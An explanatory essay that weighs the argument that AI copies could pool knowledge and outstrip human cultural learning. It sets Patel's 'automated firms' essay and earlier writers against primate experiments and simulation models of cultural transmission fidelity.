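# Could AI systems learn from one another far better than humans do?

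## What is the argument, and who makes it?

Cultural learning, also called social learning, means acquiring knowledge or skill from others by imitation, teaching or language. People get most of what they know this way, and many researchers think it explains why humans rather than some other primate came to dominate the planet. For more than a decade, some philosophers, forecasters and computer scientists have argued that AI systems could learn from one another far better than humans do, because anyone with the hardware can copy a program exactly, which nobody can do with a brain. In the boldest version of the argument, AI systems would surpass humans by about as much as humans surpassed chimpanzees.

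### The basic concepts

Cultural learning means learning from others, as when a child learns to tie shoelaces by watching a parent. Individual learning, which some of the literature calls asocial learning, means acquiring knowledge by one's own trial, observation or reasoning, as when a new tenant burns two slices of toast and then knows where to set the dial. Joseph Henrich, a Harvard professor of human evolutionary biology whose books supply much of the argument's theory, described the trade-off between the two to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution* (2025). Brain tissue needs a lot of energy, and a species can use that tissue to solve problems alone or to learn from others. Learning from others helps only if they know something useful and the world hasn't changed so much that their knowledge is out of date.

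Cumulative culture is knowledge that builds up over generations beyond what any one individual could have worked out alone. The bicycle is an example. The wheel is thousands of years old, different inventors added the roller chain and the air-filled tyre in the nineteenth century, and a clever person starting from nothing would not invent a bicycle in a lifetime. Other animals have traditions, such as birdsong and migration routes, but Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) argue in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* that humans appear uniquely adapted to pass information on accurately, through language and active teaching, so that it accumulates.

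Henrich's example was bitter cassava, a root that contains cyanide. Rinsing it improves the taste but leaves enough cyanide to build up in the body over years. South American populations developed a long preparation process that makes the root safe. The plant later reached Africa without this process, and people who ate the root fell ill.

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is stored as a large file of numbers called weights, which hold what the model learned in training. The word prediction on a phone keyboard can run from a small file of this kind, and every phone with the same version starts with the same numbers. An instance is one running copy of a model. Two people who chat with the same chatbot at the same moment are using two instances, which can run from the same weights. Context is the text or other input that an instance can use while it works, and using it doesn't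 change the weights. If someone pastes a lease into a chatbot to ask about the notice period, the lease becomes part of the context. In a new chat the next morning, the lease is gone unless the product saved a note of it and loads that note. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a forum essay, compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new lasting memories.

Much of the dispute is about the difference between weights and context. Copying weights exactly is routine. But most of what an instance learns on the job is in its context, and transferring that to every other instance is a separate problem.

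### Patel's automated firms

The fullest statement of the argument is *What fully automated firms will look like*, a 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay that Dwarkesh Patel developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, two researchers who study the economics of AI. Patel assumes that we already have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that can do basically anything a human can do, and asks what a company would look like if AIs filled every job in it. He argues that people focus on how smart a single model will be and overlook the advantages AIs have simply because they are digital.

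Patel's argument starts with copying. He asks the reader to imagine Google with a million engineers, each with the skill and tacit knowledge of Jeff Dean or Noam Shazeer, two of its most celebrated engineers. A firm has to pay to train each person separately, but it could train a model once and spread the cost over thousands of copies. It could therefore afford to give the model an extremely deep education, with a doctorate in every relevant field, decades of business case studies, and familiarity with every codebase the company relies on. A firm could also copy a small team that had worked well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects at the same time. Patel applies the same idea to managers. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees, but copies of an "AI Sundar" could replace all 30,000 middle managers and review every code change.

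Copying spreads only what the model knew when it was copied. For anything like culture to develop, the copies must also send back what they learn afterwards, a step Patel calls merging. A central "mega-Sundar" would send out specialised copies and reabsorb what they learn, somewhat as Tesla's driving software learns from the records of millions of drivers. Patel lists three ways to do this: written summaries, shared internal states (the numbers a network computes as it works) and direct edits to the weights. Machine-learning researchers use "merging" more narrowly, for combining the weights of separately trained copies. The broader term for what Patel describes is pooling, which means combining what separate instances have learned so that all of them can use it.

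The essay then turns to cultural evolution. Patel calls social learning humanity's great advantage, but one with a terrible handicap, since people cannot copy and paste knowledge between brains. Teaching a person a job takes years, sometimes decades. He suggests that top achievers in many fields are getting older because the frontier of knowledge takes longer to reach, and that talent clusters in cities because even slightly better knowledge flow between smart people is very valuable. Both points are suggestive at best, and Patel hedges the one about age with a "maybe".

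Patel's remaining claim draws on the collective brain, the idea in Henrich's book *The WEIRDest People in the World* that a society's inventiveness depends heavily on how freely information moves among its members. Patel adds that historical data suggest population size is the key input. An AI firm would surpass human societies in both respects, because its members would pass on everything they know without loss and its population would be orders of magnitude larger than the staff of today's biggest companies.

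Patel offers no experimental evidence for the words "perfect" and "every" in this part of the essay, and one of his own footnotes weakens the case for them. In it, he suggests that firms may want their AIs to keep communicating in discrete tokens, the word-sized units that language models read and write, because a narrow channel forces the sender to compress a thought into something useful. A firm that did so would give up part of the lossless exchange he promises in the main text.

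The essay then discusses selection among firms. The writer Gwern Branwen had asked why excellent companies do not clone themselves and take over the economy, and had answered that companies consist of people, who cannot be copied. An AI firm could copy its staff, habits and institutional knowledge together, so a successful firm could produce copies of itself. Patel does not go as far as predicting that a single company will own everything. He argues that internal planning drifts away from reality without an outside check, which profit and loss in a market provide.

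Patel calls the essay loose talk and says he is 25% sure that it roughly describes how firms of AGIs will work. His estimate is conditional on AGI being built and covers his whole picture of the firm, so it is not his probability that AI systems would learn from one another better than humans do. The core of the argument could hold even if some details are wrong (perhaps nobody will want 30,000 copies of one manager).

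In March 2025 Patel put a short version of the argument to Henrich, whose theory it borrows. He said AIs might make a jump in social learning as large as the one that separated humans from other primates, because they could copy everything they know, skip the teaching, exchange brain states instead of words, and grow their population without limit. Henrich saw "great potential for expanding the collective brain" but also raised worries, including that many inventions began as copying mistakes or chance meetings. When Patel pressed him, Henrich said he had no strong opinions on the matter.

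### The argument in six premises

Stripped of the firms and the Sundars, the argument runs as follows.

1. Cultural learning set humans apart from other primates.
2. Copying errors, teaching time and small numbers hold human cultural learning back.
3. AI systems can copy what they know exactly and cheaply.
4. Many instances can pool what they learn.
5. Better transmission yields more discovery.
6. The gain would be a step change, meaning a rise in capability much faster than the earlier trend would predict.

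Premises 1 and 2 are about biology, broadly defined to include anthropology. Studies of hunter-gatherers that Henrich described to Patel clearly show how much time teaching takes. Male hunters reach their physical peak in their early twenties, but the best hunters in a community are between 36 and 40, and 18-year-olds do not yet bring in enough food to feed themselves. Hunters spend the years between the two peaks learning about animals and tracks.

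Premises 3 and 4 are about engineering. Nobody disputes that a company can copy a file of weights, but pooling what the copies learn is harder. One route is continual learning, which means updating a model's weights from new experience after its main training without losing what it knew before. If pooling fails, copying still yields a million equally able workers, but they all start every job with the same knowledge, and that knowledge never grows.

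Premises 5 and 6 are forecasts. The evidence linking transmission to discovery comes from human history, so applying it to machines is an extrapolation. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, accept much of the biology but argue that AI's bottleneck is increasingly a lack of new data. They also argue that the imitation methods they reviewed in 2024 do not produce innovations that build on one another, because the behaviour to be imitated must already be in the data. If they are right, better transmission would spread discoveries faster but produce few new ones.

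In the discussion below the forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, its author raises a different doubt about the forecast of a step change. The author grants that AIs could be much better than people at preserving and transmitting knowledge. But humans do this and chimpanzees barely do, which looks like a yes-or-no difference, and it is not obvious that doing it better matters as much as doing it at all. One commenter argues that you either accumulate culture or you don't, and that the only thing left to gain is speed. Another replies that speed may be enough, because someone who was awake for only one day a month while the rest of the world carried on would be lost after a few such days.

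The premises do not all carry the same load. If cultural learning turned out not to be what set humans apart, AI systems could still gain from copying and pooling, and the thing to go would be the reason for expecting a gap on the scale of the one between humans and chimpanzees. Premise 1 is there mainly to set the size of the prediction. The full conclusion needs the whole chain, though, and chains are weaker than they feel. Someone who gave each of the six premises a 90% chance, and treated them as independent, would put only 53% on all of them together. (They are not really independent. A world in which pooling works well is probably also one in which better transmission yields more discovery.)

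### Earlier and later versions

Parts of the argument appeared before the whole, in work that was mainly about subjects other than learning. In 1994, the economist Robin Hanson wrote about how uploads, or human minds running as software, would affect wages. He argued that employers could copy whichever mind would work for the least, until pay fell to the cost of the hardware. In 2010, Carl Shulman examined how the power to copy, delete and restore minds would improve coordination among them.

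Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) combined these ideas and came much closer to premises 2, 3 and 4. Sotala compared the speed of copying a digital mind with the nine months of gestation and two or three decades that a human needs before doing productive work. Raising a child in the United States costs 216,000 to 252,000 dollars over the first 18 years. Skills could be transferred as self-contained modules, so once one mind had mastered something, it could share it with all the rest. Sotala credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) with the extreme version of this idea, in which a whole population of minds learns almost nothing individually and relies on a few common modules.

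Sotala also attached conditions that later versions of the argument tend to omit. Copying needs enough hardware to run the copies, and most of the other advantages need minds that are easy to understand and modify. Today's models meet the second condition poorly, since researchers can read every weight but still cannot extract a skill as a separate part. Sotala also addressed an early objection to the idea of a step change. James Bach had argued in 2010 that corporations, churches and universities are already agents more powerful than any individual, so AGI would give them more power but not a new kind of power. Sotala answered that organisations become less efficient as they grow, fall prey to small interest groups within them, and cannot use the methods available to minds that copy themselves. The philosopher John Danaher named the general claim the "Decisive Advantage Thesis" in a discussion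 carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET).

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave a vivid early statement of the pooling premise, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. Bostrom wrote that a billion copies of a program could synchronise their databases periodically, so that each has everything any of them learned in the previous hour. He added that direct memory transfer requires minds to store information in a standard format, so not every pair of minds could swap memories easily. Copies of one model already share a format, which may be why later writers discuss copies much more than different AI systems teaching one another.

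In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo names cultural learning as one of the routes to superintelligence, along with duplication and recursive self-improvement. He writes that duplicating an AGI is so easy and useful that we should expect collective AGIs by default, a line quoted in *Commentary on AGI safety from first principles*.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that AI systems already learn from one another far better than humans do. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023), he says that thousands of identical digital agents can each study a different dataset and share the results by averaging the changes to their weights. He says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. MIT Sloan quotes him more briefly: "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others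 know it." This is accurate for training, where developers run many copies in parallel and combine their updates. But when chatbots are working with customers, what one instance learns from a user's lease is not passed on to the others.

By December 2024, Patel was discussing AI firms alongside human evolution on the podcast Clearer Thinking (2024). Since his essay, he has increasingly emphasized the gap between training and work. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes him as predicting that once AIs learn on the job as humans do, the combined experience of all the copies could produce something like an intelligence explosion, even with no further progress in algorithms. Mowshowitz thinks learning on the job is less essential, and expects models that never do it to transform the economy anyway.

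In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel again named the sharing of knowledge across copies as a key advantage of future AGIs, but he also described an obstacle. Most jobs need skills specific to one company or laboratory, such as a biologist's judgement about whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looks like one. People pick up these skills without a specially built training programme, but AIs had no robust and efficient way to do the same. Eight months later, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel (2026) worked through the consequences for regulation and business once AIs carry experience over from one session to the next, which he still described as a future development.

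## Did cultural learning set humans apart from other primates?

Adult humans can do many things that no chimpanzee can, but comparing adults doesn't reveal why. Adult humans have spent decades learning from other people, and they also have brains about three times the size of a great ape's, so either difference could explain the gap. Psychologists who want to separate the two therefore test young children, who have a still-developing human brain but haven't yet been to school.

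### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans (*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, 2007). The apes lived in sanctuaries and care centres in Africa and Indonesia, and most were older than the children (the chimpanzees averaged ten years old). Each participant took three to five hours to complete the tasks, spread over several days.

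Some tasks concerned objects, such as tracking a hidden reward, picking the larger of two quantities or using a stick to reach food. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution after watching it. Herrmann and colleagues expected the children to be ahead only on the social tasks, whereas greater general intelligence should have put them ahead on both. Their cultural intelligence hypothesis is that humans evolved special skills for learning what their group knows, and that most other human abilities grow out of those skills.

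| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind (what others see or intend) | 65% | 40% | 36% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children matched the chimpanzees on the tasks involving objects and scored about twice as high on the social tasks. The gap was widest for copying a demonstrated solution.

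Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks only on average. Chimpanzees were far better at using the stick (74% against 23%), while children were better at inferring from a noise where the reward was. The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* reports that the children did better only at social learning, which overstates the result because they also led on three of the four causality tasks. Herrmann and colleagues concede that this could instead mean humans are good at reasoning about hidden causes of every sort, including other people's thoughts.

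The children may also have had a lead in physical reasoning that guessing hid. A participant could succeed by luck on 90% of the physical tasks but on only 33% of the social ones, and lucky guesses pull everyone's scores closer together. Guessing is less of a problem for the copying result, which is hard to produce by luck, but that result rests on just three trials per participant.

A more obvious problem is that the demonstrator was human, and a chimpanzee may not care to copy a human. Henrich and Tennie, in *Cultural Evolution in Chimpanzees and Humans*, describe an experiment that avoids this. Two-year-old children and four species of great ape each watched a member of their own species solve eight tasks, each of which could be solved in two ways. On their first attempts, only the children showed any sign of copying the method they had seen. The apes showed some copying only when the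 researchers combined repeated trials, and only on one of the two sets of tasks. The experiment included only 36 apes, but its result agrees with the larger study. Henrich and Tennie argue that how animals copy matters less for culture than how often and how accurately they do it: "A little imitation is the same as no imitation in many situations."

### A puzzle box with three levels

Cumulative culture requires more than copying a single trick, because each step builds on the last. In 2012, Kevin Laland, a biologist at the University of St Andrews, and his colleagues tested for it by giving children and animals a puzzle box, as described in Scientific American's *Sharing the Wealth (of Knowledge)*. The box had three levels of increasing difficulty. Sliding a panel solved the first, and sliding a panel and pushing a button solved the second, so a trick learned at one level was part of the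 answer to the next. The rewards also improved at each level. Children got bigger, more sparkly stickers, and animals got snacks they wanted more, such as grapes.

Small groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys, and three- and four-year-old children worked on the box. All three species did well at the first level, but most of the chimpanzees and capuchins failed at the second and third. The children got further and behaved differently. They talked, told each other what to do, copied one another and shared their stickers, whereas chimpanzee mothers snatched food from their own offspring.

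Laland concluded that humans accumulate knowledge because they help one another learn. The psychologist Robert Kurzban praised the experiment but noted that its findings are correlational. He suggested repeating it with children who are not allowed to speak, to see how much of their advantage came from language. The primatologist Frans de Waal added that a sticker is easier to share than food, and that it is much harder to show that an animal lacks an ability than that it has one. Both objections are fair. The experiment shows that the children built on earlier solutions and that most of the animals didn't, but it can't separate the effects of teaching, talking and sharing.

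It also leaves the order of events open. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* interprets Laland's team as proposing that teaching and the other helpful habits came first and cumulative culture followed. But cumulative culture could also have promoted teaching and those habits, because good learners and good teachers gain more once there is a lot worth knowing. A theory in which each strengthens the other would cover both possibilities.

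### The Cultural Brain Hypothesis

Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues (2018) built such a theory as a computer simulation in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*. Each simulated individual has a brain of size *b* and an amount of useful knowledge *a*, which cannot exceed *b*. The simulation starts with 50 groups of ten individuals, all with tiny brains, no knowledge and no tendency to learn from others. Every generation then passes through four stages.

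1. **Birth.** Groups that know more can support more members. Offspring inherit their parent's brain size and tendency to learn from others, with occasional random mutations.
2. **Learning.** Each newborn learns either alone or from its parent, and may later learn a second time, either alone or from other, more knowledgeable adults. Learning alone yields an amount that depends on the learner's own brain. Learning from someone else yields an amount that depends on what that individual knows, multiplied by the fidelity of transmission.
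3. **Migration.** One individual in ten moves to another group.
4. **Selection.** Large brains raise the risk of dying before reproducing, and knowledge lowers it.

Suppose an individual with a brain of size 50 could learn 25 units of knowledge alone, on average. If it instead copies someone who knows 40 units, at 90% fidelity, it learns 36 on average. If nobody nearby knows more than 20 units, it learns more alone. The amount each individual learns varies randomly, so a copier occasionally ends up knowing more than the individual it copied. These lucky errors are one source of new knowledge in the simulation.

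The risk of dying before reproducing is (b²/10,000) × e^(−λa/b), where b is brain size, a is the amount of knowledge in the brain, and λ measures how much knowledge improves survival. An individual with an empty brain of size 50 has a 25% risk. If the brain is full and λ is 1, the risk falls to about 9%. An individual with an empty brain of size 100 is certain to die. Large brains therefore evolve only where there is enough knowledge to fill them.

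This produces a feedback loop under some conditions. Individuals who are good at learning alone accumulate knowledge, which makes copying worthwhile, and those who choose well whom to copy gather more than anyone could have discovered alone. That knowledge supports larger brains and larger groups, and larger groups have more knowledge to copy. Muthukrishna and colleagues counted a species as having cumulative culture when a typical member would have less than a 0.1% chance of reaching the group's average knowledge alone.

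Most simulated species remained mainly individual learners, with at most a little copying. The take-off needed very accurate transmission: close to 100% fidelity when the simulation began with individual learners, and above about 85% when it began with social ones. It also needed surroundings in which knowledge brought large benefits, and ancestors who were good at learning alone, but not so good that copying added nothing. Reproduction also had to be fairly evenly shared. When the most knowledgeable individuals had most of the offspring, brains grew quickly at first, but the population lost the variety that social learning needed and often died out. The fidelity threshold may be exaggerated, since Muthukrishna and colleagues say their assumptions were somewhat unfavourable to social learning.

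Muthukrishna and colleagues compared their simulated species with real primates. Among simulated species that relied mainly on social learning, the correlation between brain size and group size was 0.72, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 in real primates. The match was worse for the length of childhood, where the correlation with brain size was 0.17 in the simulation and 0.61 in real primates, although the two measures of childhood are not quite the same. The researchers did not tune the simulation to fit these figures and claim only a qualitative match.

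A simulation like this can show that a mechanism would work if its assumptions held, but not that our ancestors took this path. The main assumptions here (bigger brains are harder on the body, bigger brains store more, and knowledge helps survival) are easy to accept. Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, also found a plausible runaway process in a separate simulation, so the effect is probably not a quirk of one program. Their runaway was more likely when some of the copied behaviours helped the individual and others helped the group.

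### Were bigger brains enough?

In the simulation, brains and culture grow together, but Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi think the brain mattered most. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), they argue that humans differ from other primates mainly in how much information they can store and move between memory, attention, learning and other systems in a given time. They trace this to genetic changes that increased the density of neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. On their account, humans evolved no special adaptation for imitation or for reading other minds, only more of what other primates already had.

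Cantlon and Piantadosi object that researchers in almost every field have proposed a different ability as the one that set humans apart, from grammar to detecting cheats, and that these proposals can't all be right. Humans also do better at basic tasks that have nothing to do with social life, such as remembering objects and holding a sequence in mind. And other primates achieve partial success on nearly every ability that someone has called uniquely human. In puzzle-box experiments, some chimpanzees and capuchins learned one-stage and two-stage solutions from others, but only children learned the three-stage ones. Cantlon and Piantadosi would expect this result if the animals ran out of capacity.

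The toddler study is weaker evidence against them than it looks. A general increase in capacity should have put the children ahead on the physical tasks too, and they were not ahead. But guessing narrowed the range of physical scores, and a two-year-old's brain is still developing. Herrmann and colleagues also found that the children were better than either ape species at controlling impulses, which is a general ability rather than a social one.

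But capacity alone doesn't explain where the knowledge came from. Cantlon and Piantadosi stress that people have to acquire language, mathematics and technology, and they describe their theory as compatible with versions of the cultural account that emphasise learning and memory. In Henrich's cassava example, the Africans who fell ill presumably had as much mental capacity as the South Americans and lacked only the recipe. Most plausibly, larger brains made it possible to learn a great deal, and culture supplied most of what there was to learn. None of these experiments can show how much of the gap each accounts for.

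### Chimpanzees and bees that learned what they could not invent

Two experiments published on the same day in March 2024 challenged the idea that only humans can learn from one another things they could not have worked out alone. Many researchers had long used this ability to distinguish human culture from animal culture.

The first, *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024), studied two groups of chimpanzees, 66 animals in total, at a sanctuary in Zambia. The researchers installed boxes that released peanuts if a chimpanzee fetched a wooden ball, pulled out a drawer, put the ball in and let the drawer close. In three months no chimpanzee worked this out, despite hundreds of attempts. The British Psychological Society's *Chimps and bees can also perform “uniquely human” behaviour* (2024) reports that the animals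 wrenched the lid off twice.

The researchers then trained one female from each group, in eight sessions of 20 minutes, and returned them to their groups. Scientific American's *Scientists Thought Only Humans Learn Complex Behaviors from Others. They Were Wrong* reports that the two females opened the boxes at least 1,000 times each, and that over five weeks 14 of the 64 untrained chimpanzees, about a fifth, learned to do it, each after watching at least nine times.

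In the second experiment, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, built a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way before it could push a red tab and reach sugar water. The first push brought no reward, which made the task difficult. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 or 72 hours, spread over 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened one. Even training a demonstrator took about two days, and it only worked when the researchers put a temporary reward under the blue tab.

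Bridges and colleagues then paired trained bees with 15 untrained ones. Five of the 15 learned the whole sequence, though they had never received a reward for the first step. All five had watched demonstrators that squeezed between the two tabs in one continuous movement. Five other bees were paired with a demonstrator that made two separate pushes, and none of them learned the sequence. A bee that closely followed a squeezing demonstrator would have made much the same movements, so it may not have needed to imitate in any demanding sense. Only two of the learners went on to open ten or more boxes alone, and the researchers can't rule out that one bee in a million would solve the box unaided.

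Both experiments weaken the claim that only humans can learn from others what they can't invent. But neither shows accumulation, because human trainers supplied the solution and no animal was reported to have added a further step. Wild bumblebees in temperate regions would have little chance to accumulate knowledge across generations, since a colony normally dies within a year and the young queens start again with little experience.

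The chimpanzee result also suggests that poor copying isn't the only reason chimpanzee culture stays simple. The groups had lacked an inventor, but once two animals had the skill, it spread to 14 more in five weeks. However, the researchers had chosen a task that chimpanzees would fail to solve alone, so the experiment can't show how often a lack of invention holds back culture in the wild. Reluctance to change may be another obstacle. *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* describes chimpanzees that had learned a laborious way to get a reward from a box and then saw a better one. Only a small minority switched while the old method still worked, but most switched when the researchers made it much less efficient.

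### Accumulating, or open-ended?

Some evidence suggests that animal traditions do accumulate. Bridges and colleagues describe Japanese macaques that began washing sweet potatoes in 1953, after a young female called Imo started dipping hers in a stream. Within a decade the monkeys were washing them in seawater between bites, perhaps for the flavour. In an experiment, pigeons flew home repeatedly from an unfamiliar place, and pairs whose members the researchers gradually replaced found efficient routes sooner than fixed pairs or single birds. A lone pigeon could in theory have found the same route, so this falls short of the human case. Researchers have proposed wild chimpanzees' nut-cracking and honey-gathering as stronger examples, but *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* points out that nobody watched these techniques develop, so researchers have to infer their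 history.

In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) compared human culture with animal cultures and with other ways in which parents affect their offspring, including epigenetic inheritance, in which parents pass on changes in how genes work without changes to the genes themselves. They argue that neither accumulation nor accurate transmission is unique to humans, so neither is likely to explain the success of human culture. They propose that human culture is special because it is open-ended. Animal cultures affect a few important activities, such as courtship and feeding, while human cultures cover an enormous and growing range, from clothing and table manners to storytelling.

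Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of the Cultural Brain Hypothesis, in which accurate transmission is the key to the take-off. It is compatible with a weaker reading, in which accurate transmission is necessary but not unique to humans, and in the simulation it was only one of several conditions. But the simulation represents all knowledge, from finding water to making tools, as a single quantity, so it can't show why one species kept finding new kinds of things to know while others kept refining a song or a feeding technique.

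### How long the change took, and what the AI argument needs

The human and chimpanzee lineages separated five to six million years ago, and Muthukrishna and colleagues ran their simulation for 200,000 generations to cover that period. The take-off they wanted to explain happened over roughly the last two million years. Herrmann and colleagues place the decisive social skills later than the *Homo erectus* of one to two million years ago, because its children's brains grew more like those of chimpanzees and its groups left few signs of distinct cultures. At 25 to 30 years per generation, one to two million years is roughly 33,000 to 80,000 generations.

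On Cantlon and Piantadosi's account, the change presumably kept pace with brain size, which more than tripled over the last few million years. Open-endedness is harder to date because no single feature of a skull shows a widening range of activities. Over all of these periods, natural selection could change the learners themselves. Once the learners exist, culture can change much faster, so the millions of years are a poor guide to how quickly knowledge can build up, and whether they are any guide to AI is a separate question.

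The claim that culture mattered is well supported, but the AI argument depends on the stronger claim that better transmission produced much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees. The Cultural Brain Hypothesis comes closest to supporting this, although even in that account the take-off depended on ancestors who were already good at learning alone. If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, the closest AI equivalent to what happened in human evolution is a more capable individual model, not better copying between models. If Morgan and Feldman are right, AI systems could copy one another perfectly and still, like songbirds, pass on only a narrow set of skills.

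## How much would perfect copying and free teaching add?

According to premise 2, copying errors, teaching time and small populations hold human cultural learning back. Researchers have modelled each of these limits mathematically. The models were designed for humans and other animals, but they give a rough idea of how much AI systems would gain by escaping each limit. Larger populations add surprisingly little. Exact copying and free teaching could add a great deal, but mainly for skills that are hard to learn, and only if the learners keep finding new things worth copying.

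### How long a skill survives

Suppose a baker teaches a recipe to one apprentice, who later teaches it to another, and so on. If each handover succeeds with probability p, an average of 1/(1 − p) bakers will know the recipe before it dies out. That is 10 bakers at 90%, 20 at 95%, 100 at 99% and 1,000 at 99.9%. Halving the failure rate doubles the average, and with perfect copying the recipe would never die out.

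Long procedures are harder to pass on because the learner has to get every step right. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) describes how hunter-gatherers in Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven different tools. An apprentice with a 95% chance of learning each step correctly would have only a 49% chance of learning all 14. At 99% per step, the chance rises to 87%, but for a procedure of 140 steps it would be only 24%. Better copying therefore allows more complicated skills as well as longer-lasting ones.

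Skills rarely depend on a single line of apprentices, though. If every baker trained two apprentices, each with a 90% chance of learning the recipe, and the trade could grow without limit, the recipe would have about a 1% chance of dying out. Societies already make up for imperfect copying by having many people learn the same thing. Exact copying would therefore do little to preserve a widely taught skill like baking, but much more to preserve one that only a few ageing specialists still have.

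Kevin Laland, whose team built the three-level puzzle box, writes in *Darwin's Unfinished Symphony* (reviewed by Kling in *The Social Learning Animal*) that a small increase in copying fidelity can turn short-lived habits into "virtually immortal" ones.

All of this treats learning as copying, but the anthropologist Dan Sperber and others argue that learners instead mostly reconstruct ideas from partial evidence, using what they already know. Someone who retells a joke rarely repeats the exact words, and if the previous teller muddled the middle, a listener who got the point can repair it. Errors therefore don't just accumulate with each retelling, because people with similar minds keep correcting the idea towards a version that makes sense to them.

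*Replication and emergence in cultural transmission* tries to combine the two views. It proposes that learners copy visible movements closely, largely regardless of their purpose, and that this keeps traditions going. Truskanov and Prat, in *Cultural transmission in an ever-changing world*, argue that precise copying works well in a world that never changes but may fail when conditions vary, and that learners who copy by trial and error may do better. For example, an apprentice who copies the baking time to the minute will burn the bread in a hotter oven.

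If people reconstruct much of what they learn, human culture loses less than the chain calculation implies, and perfect copying would add less to it. But reconstruction works only when learners know enough to fill the gaps. Nobody could work out from the taste of cassava root how to make it safe to eat. Copying an AI model, unlike copying a text or a movement, also copies whatever the original used to make sense of things. A copied model is more like a copied baker than a copied recipe, and it could presumably adjust to a hotter oven as well as the original could.

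### Keeping knowledge and adding to it

A skill can survive forever without anyone improving it. *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) therefore compares the importance of accurate copying with that of the different ways of creating new knowledge.

They simulated groups that each began with two simple traits, meaning pieces of knowledge such as a technique. Each group then went through 5,000 events of four possible kinds:

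- inventing a simple trait from scratch, from a list of ten
- combining two existing traits
- modifying an existing trait
- losing a trait, with less useful traits more likely to go.

The probabilities of the four events added up to 1, and Lewis and Laland tried many mixtures. The simulation does not model individual learners. Lewis and Laland used the rate of loss as a stand-in for fidelity, because more accurate copying makes a group less likely to lose a trait.

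They scored each group on how many traits it had and how complex and useful those traits were. Taken alone, the loss rate explained 75% of the variation in scores, compared with 30% for the rate of combination and 10% for modification. The rate of invention had no significant effect. Culture accumulated only when the loss rate was 0.5 or lower, with a big jump between 0.5 and 0.4. The simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues also had a fidelity threshold.

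The threshold of 0.5 is partly a result of arithmetic. The four probabilities add up to 1, so at a loss rate of 0.5 a group loses traits as often as it gains them. At a loss rate of 0.4, a group gains a trait in 60% of events and loses one in 40%, so it has roughly 1,000 traits after 5,000 events. Lower loss also meant more creativity in this set-up, so Lewis and Laland ran further simulations in which each rate could vary independently. Loss still mattered most, but modification now mattered more than combination.

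The model's design also partly explains why invention had a weak effect. There were only 10 simple traits to discover (though doubling the number to 20 gave similar results), and nobody could invent a complex trait from scratch. Lewis and Laland acknowledge that this rules out heroic inventors, but say historians of technology have found little evidence of such people.

The benefit of perfect copying depends on how much knowledge a society loses now. If a society's gains and losses are 0.6 and 0.4, ending the losses would make its knowledge grow three times as fast. If they are 0.8 and 0.2, growth would speed up by only a third. Nobody knows which is closer to the human case, and Lewis and Laland note that there were no data on typical copying fidelity in any species. Writing, schools and libraries have presumably reduced human losses a great deal, which suggests the smaller figure is closer,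 at least for knowledge that people can write down.

Low losses don't guarantee rapid growth, either. Lewis and Laland also considered a case where events such as invention, combination and modification came more often as the number of traits increased. With a loss rate of 0.4, knowledge then grew exponentially in groups where combination and modification were common, but levelled off where invention from scratch made up a larger share of events. Groups that rarely lost anything and constantly modified what they had also accumulated many poor variants without settling on a best one, so perfect memory makes it more important to choose what to copy.

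One kind of improvement doesn't need accurate copying. Dalmaijer (2022), in *Cumulative culture spontaneously emerges in social navigators with imprecise memory*, simulated pairs of travellers based on the homing-pigeon experiment. Each traveller had a rough sense of where the goal was, a tendency to stay near its companion, an imprecise memory of earlier routes and a reluctance to turn sharply. The travellers could not teach, judge results or deliberately communicate.

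Each pair made 60 journeys, and a newcomer replaced the more experienced traveller after every 12. Routes improved from one generation to the next. The newcomer benefited from following a companion that remembered a route. The experienced traveller benefited too, because a newcomer with no remembered route was more likely to stray towards the goal than away from it, which pulled the pair onto a slightly straighter path. When Dalmaijer removed either the memory or the tendency to stay together, the improvement between generations largely disappeared.

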